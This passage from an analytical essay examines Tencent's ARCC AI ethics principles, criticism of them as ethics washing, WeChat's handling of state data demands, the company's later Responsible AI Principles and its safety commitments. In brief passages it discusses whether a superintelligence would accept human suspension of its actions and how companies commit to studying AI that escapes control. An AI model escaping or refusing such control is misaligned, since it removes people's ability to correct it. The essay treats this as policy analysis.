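The last type would cover a driverless car, but it might not cover an AI agent that writes software inside a laboratory, where the danger depends more on what the agent can do than on the setting. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces to work out how the reviews should run. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the growing risks that prompted the programme, and both arise in systems that people can switch off.

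Some Chinese academics think that reviews and laws will not be enough for superintelligence. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report for the 2026 World AI Conference, Yang, Chen and colleagues propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines. Software would detect ethical conflicts, suspend them and pass them to people for a decision. This is meant to secure "humanity’s ultimate decision-making authority". Si had written that humans must always be in charge, and Yang and colleagues at least describe a step at which they would take charge. But that step works only if the AI accepts the suspension and waits for an answer. A superintelligence that did so reliably would already be under human control, so Yang and colleagues assume much of what the contracts are supposed to achieve.

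## What commentators said and what Tencent did afterwards

Few people outside Tencent have written about ARCC, and most of them gave it a sentence or two. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) mentions it once, as a sign that Chinese technology companies were taking the initiative on AI ethics. The paper misquotes the second word as "reliance" and doesn't discuss what any of the four principles means.

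Arcesati's 2021 study for MERICS contains the only real assessment of the text. Arcesati judged ARCC the most detailed set of principles from a Chinese company, but this is modest praise because the comparison was with a handful of high-level codes. Arcesati also found that Tencent, Baidu and Megvii all stressed much the same things: robustness, human oversight, privacy and accountability. A footnote in the study dates the institute's web page on ARCC to 9 April 2020. If that page is the English outline, the institute posted it almost a year after Si's article, although the outline's wording looks older.

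Other commentary from the period concerns Tencent more generally. Danit Gal's essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, covers a proposal Ma made to China's legislature in March 2019, but not ARCC. WARC's report on Lau and an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, which Jordan Schneider and Jeffrey Ding translated, are both about the company's slogan "Tech for Good".

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (Zhu, 2022) reviews 262 Chinese journal articles on AI ethics, nearly all from 2019 and 2020. The guidelines these articles cited most were the GDPR, the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Zhu mentions a Tencent document only in passing. The articles rarely criticised Chinese companies. They used Google as an example of unethical AI 41 times, and Baidu five times. Zhu suggests that scholars may have wanted to avoid controversy,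 or that journals filtered out such criticism. The journals' silence about ARCC therefore does not show that scholars approved of it.

### The charge of ethics washing

Zhu defines ethics washing as issuing non-binding guidelines to escape regulation. TechNode used the term in an advertisement for its own conference, directly below its May 2019 reprint of Si's article. It asked whether Chinese technology leaders' new interest in safety was "just 'ethics washing'". The question was not about ARCC specifically, and TechNode gave no evidence either way.

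Arcesati argued that few Chinese companies had turned their principles into procedures, and that it was unclear whether the principles had changed how anyone developed AI. Megvii was one of the few with an ethics committee, but one of the international members it listed said he had never joined. Arcesati did not examine Tencent's procedures separately. Si had noted that Google and Microsoft had internal ethics boards, but did not announce one for Tencent.

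EOS, the part of the fund manager Federated Hermes that presses companies to improve their conduct, published its expectations on AI in May 2019, the month Si's article appeared. It later recommended that Tencent adopt principles for the ethical use of AI, according to Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023). EOS apparently didn't treat ARCC as company policy, either because it had not heard of ARCC or because it did not think the institute's text committed the company.

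The second explanation fits the view that Zhou Yu, who wrote the Huxiu article, expressed that July. In the translation Schneider published in *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*, Zhou said that the Tencent Research Institute was far from the centre of the company and could not represent it. Zhou was discussing Tech for Good, but the point applies even more to ARCC, because the institute wrote nearly all of it.

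Zhou also thought that Tech for Good had a strong element of government relations. In an introduction to the translation, Schneider linked Ma's interest in social responsibility to the government's freeze on approvals for making money from video games, which had badly hurt Tencent's earnings in 2018. On this view, Tencent was trying to please a regulator that had already punished it, rather than using ethics to keep regulation away. The freeze may explain why Ma promoted the slogan, but not where it came from, because according to Zhou, Tencent had used it internally since 2017.

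### WeChat and the state

A more serious objection is that Tencent could not keep some of ARCC's promises even if it meant every word. The institute wrote that people should have privacy, information and a way to challenge decisions. A company cannot guarantee these on its own authority if the state can order it to censor messages or hand over data. The evidence about WeChat varies in strength:

- Schneider wrote in 2019 that Tencent claimed not to store messages, but that police clearly had access to chat records. He gave no source for this.
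- In 2020 EOS raised reports of inappropriate surveillance of WeChat accounts registered to foreign users.
- In May 2023 EOS asked Tencent about an allegation from Sustainalytics, a ratings firm, that its content moderation and sharing of user data with the Chinese government breached a United Nations principle for businesses.
- Under WeChat's own policy, Tencent verifies government demands for user data and complies with the law when they are valid.
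- By December 2023, Tencent had not published regular figures on such demands, although EOS had asked for them.

The last two points are the best supported, because Tencent checked the facts in the Federated Hermes case study, and they are enough to sustain the objection. Tencent accepts that it hands over data when the law requires it, but without figures nobody outside the company can tell how often that happens. Companies in other countries also obey valid orders, but Arcesati found that Chinese data protection rules left the government with almost unlimited power to use citizens' data for public security. A WeChat user might learn why an algorithm recommended one article but be unable to find out who had another one removed.

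This objection matters most for "comprehensible" and for the privacy points under "reliable". It doesn't affect every part of ARCC, since Tencent can test a driverless car properly, or make an app usable for blind people, without the state interfering.

### How Tencent's executives answered

In a 2019 interview with the Financial Times, summarised by WARC, Lau said that Tencent cared more about privacy because it had begun as a social network, and that it had to uphold its integrity "above the requirements of the law". That is a reasonable answer to worries about commercial misuse, since a company can choose to collect less data than the law allows. But Tencent also said, in its comment on the EOS case study, that it tried to comply with all laws wherever it operated. Where a law requires it to disclose private data, it can't both comply and protect privacy.

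Si had a better answer to the charge of ethics washing. In the article on ARCC, Si described a spectrum of rules, with ethics as its lightest part:

1. Social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation, which is where Si put ARCC
2. Binding standards and regulations, such as those for driverless cars
3. Criminal law, to punish people who use AI maliciously
4. International law, such as a possible convention on lethal autonomous weapons

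Si expected new laws for AI and did not offer ARCC as a substitute for them. Someone trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to write this, although a company risks little by predicting laws in general terms.

Ma's March 2019 proposal to the legislature had gone further. Huanqiu summarised its three parts that May. First, Ma wanted the state to write ethical guidelines for new technologies, and regulators to work with companies, academics and the public on rules for each sector. He also wanted the government to support ethics reviews, self-regulatory bodies and industry standards, and to promote a common global framework for AI ethics. Second, he wanted lawmakers to speed up work on data and AI, including safety standards and measures against new kinds of crime. Third, he wanted schools and training programmes to teach technology ethics and digital literacy.

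This is good evidence against ethics washing in Zhu's sense, because Ma was asking the state for rules. Many Chinese scholars also wanted legislation. Zhu counted 69 proposals for it in the articles, and 52 for ethical principles. Ma's proposal would still have given companies a large role, since he listed ethics review under self-regulation. The government later made such reviews compulsory for some AI projects.

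Neither Si nor Ma addressed the objection about WeChat. Most of the rules they discussed would restrain companies and criminals, and the state would write and enforce them. Only the international law at the far end of Si's spectrum could bind a government, and Si's example of it concerned weapons rather than surveillance.

### From slogan to company rules

Tencent absorbed ARCC into Tech for Good. According to Zhou, Ma announced the company's new vision and mission in a WeChat post on 4 May 2019, but Tencent's website still had the old wording in July. The previous mission was to improve the quality of life through internet services. Tencent's later annual reports use the phrase "Value for Users, Tech for Good".

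In a message to the World AI Conference on 9 July 2020, which he was too unwell to attend, Ma said people must strive to make AI knowable, controllable, available and reliable to achieve "AI for good". He called this a problem for the whole world and kept the four words in their original order. Futu News (2020) published the message with the speech by Ren Yuxin, Tencent's chief operating officer, who spoke in Ma's place. Ren treated the four words as a single principle that would push Tencent towards transparency, inclusion, responsibility and security. These four aims match Ma's words one for one if "responsibility" stands for "controllable", which fits the part of Ma's 2018 question about who answers for an AI's decisions.

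Tencent Research Institute followed up on "comprehensible" mainly with a report on explainable AI. *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), its announcement of 21 January, called the report the first of its kind in China and said it would offer ideas and practices for opening the algorithmic "black box". EOS, which dates the report to 2021, says it covered regulation, principles for development and industry practice. Si had given no Tencent example in 2019, so a report covering industry practice at least began to fill that gap.

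The clearest sign that ARCC reached Tencent's internal rules is the company's AI Data Security Management Policy, which IMD, a Swiss business school, dates to September 2023. According to Federated Hermes, all of Tencent's businesses must follow the policy, which is "guided by the four principles of availability, reliability, comprehensibility, and controllability". Its stated requirements include collecting as little data as possible, obeying the law and sorting data into categories. These mostly concern the privacy side of "reliable" and don't cover how to keep a system under human control.

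Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2023* describes two further steps, an AI Technology Committee to review projects and an approval process for new products that generate content. Ma wrote in the report that teams must decide "what we can but will not do" before they commit resources, but he gave no example of anything Tencent had declined to do. By then, Tencent had begun to use the four words less in English. EqualOcean, a business news site, listed all four in its account of the report, but the corresponding passage in the English version refers only to "AI governance principles".

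### The five Responsible AI Principles

Tencent now has a different list, of five Responsible AI Principles. Its web page on them is undated and does not mention ARCC, but Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026) includes the same five. The report's executive summary lists formalising the company's commitment to them as a 2025 achievement. The list therefore probably dates from that year, although Ma had used the phrase "responsible AI principles" in the previous report.

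| Current principle | Closest part of ARCC | Added | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI should always serve humanity | Available, and the point on superintelligence under controllable | Tech for Good | Reaching as many people as possible |
| 2. Tencent manages risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and prevents misuse | Reliable, and fairness under available | Misuse | Audits and impact assessments |
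| 3. Tencent identifies and responds to risks from research through to operation | Reliable and controllable | "Safety red lines" | Human control, human responsibility, AGI and superintelligence |
| 4. Tencent tells users what AI can and cannot do | Comprehensible | Labels ("identifiers") | Challenging decisions and obtaining relief |
| 5. Tencent works with others on standards and responsible use | None | The whole principle | – |

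The new list improves on ARCC in two ways. Four of its five principles describe what "we" do, so they apply to Tencent, while the ARCC headings only described what AI should be. The new list also covers misuse, which Ma warned about in 2018.

The losses are larger. Users no longer have a stated right to challenge a decision or obtain relief. In the 2025 report, Tencent says it records and analyses complaints to improve its models, which may help later users but doesn't commit Tencent to doing anything for the person who complained. The principle of human control is also gone, even though AI agents now act with much less supervision than anything Tencent offered in 2018.

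Tencent refers to "safety red lines" but doesn't list any or explain who sets them. In AI safety, a red line usually means something a system must never do, or a level of danger at which developers must stop. Tencent says that setting red lines helps the company to "identify security hazards or emergencies rapidly", so they sound more like an alarm than a limit on what it will build.

### Safety commitments and outside checks

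Tencent's Shenzhen subsidiary was among the 17 first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024, and Ma confirmed the signature in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024*. Signatories promise to appoint a leader for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and have specialists attack their models in tests before release (red-teaming). They also promise to protect data and infrastructure, disclose their safety measures, and study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The promise to study uncontrollable elements is the closest Tencent has come since ARCC to addressing AI that escapes control.

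AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that these commitments closely mirror the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The one important difference is that the Chinese text has baselines but does not commit companies to stop if a model is too risky. Under the Seoul text, MLex (2025) reported, companies publish a safety framework and agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds.

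Tencent does not appear to have published a frontier safety policy of the kind described in the Seoul commitments, which would set out dangerous capabilities and what the company would do if it found them. The chapter on responsible AI in its 2025 report doesn't mention one. Tencent describes red-teaming, a platform for auditing models, joint reviews by technical, security and legal staff before launch, and monitoring afterwards, but gives no test results. Its AI committee, which checks AI projects, consists of technical leads from the same business groups that build them.

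Tencent's models are strong enough for this to matter. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) quoted a view from Anthropic that Tencent's Hunyuan was "by some measures" world class and possibly the best model with downloadable weights at the time. That judgement did not cover safety. The outside recognition in Tencent's 2025 report doesn't establish whether the models are safe either. Tencent Cloud holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, but a company can meet that standard without anyone testing its models for dangerous abilities. The research firms Gartner and Forrester listed Tencent Cloud as a supplier of security products.

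According to Tencent, Hunyuan became one of the first large language models to pass an official Chinese test of security and general ability on 22 December 2023. Tencent did not report what the security part involved, and a pass from 2023 can't show how safe its newer models are.
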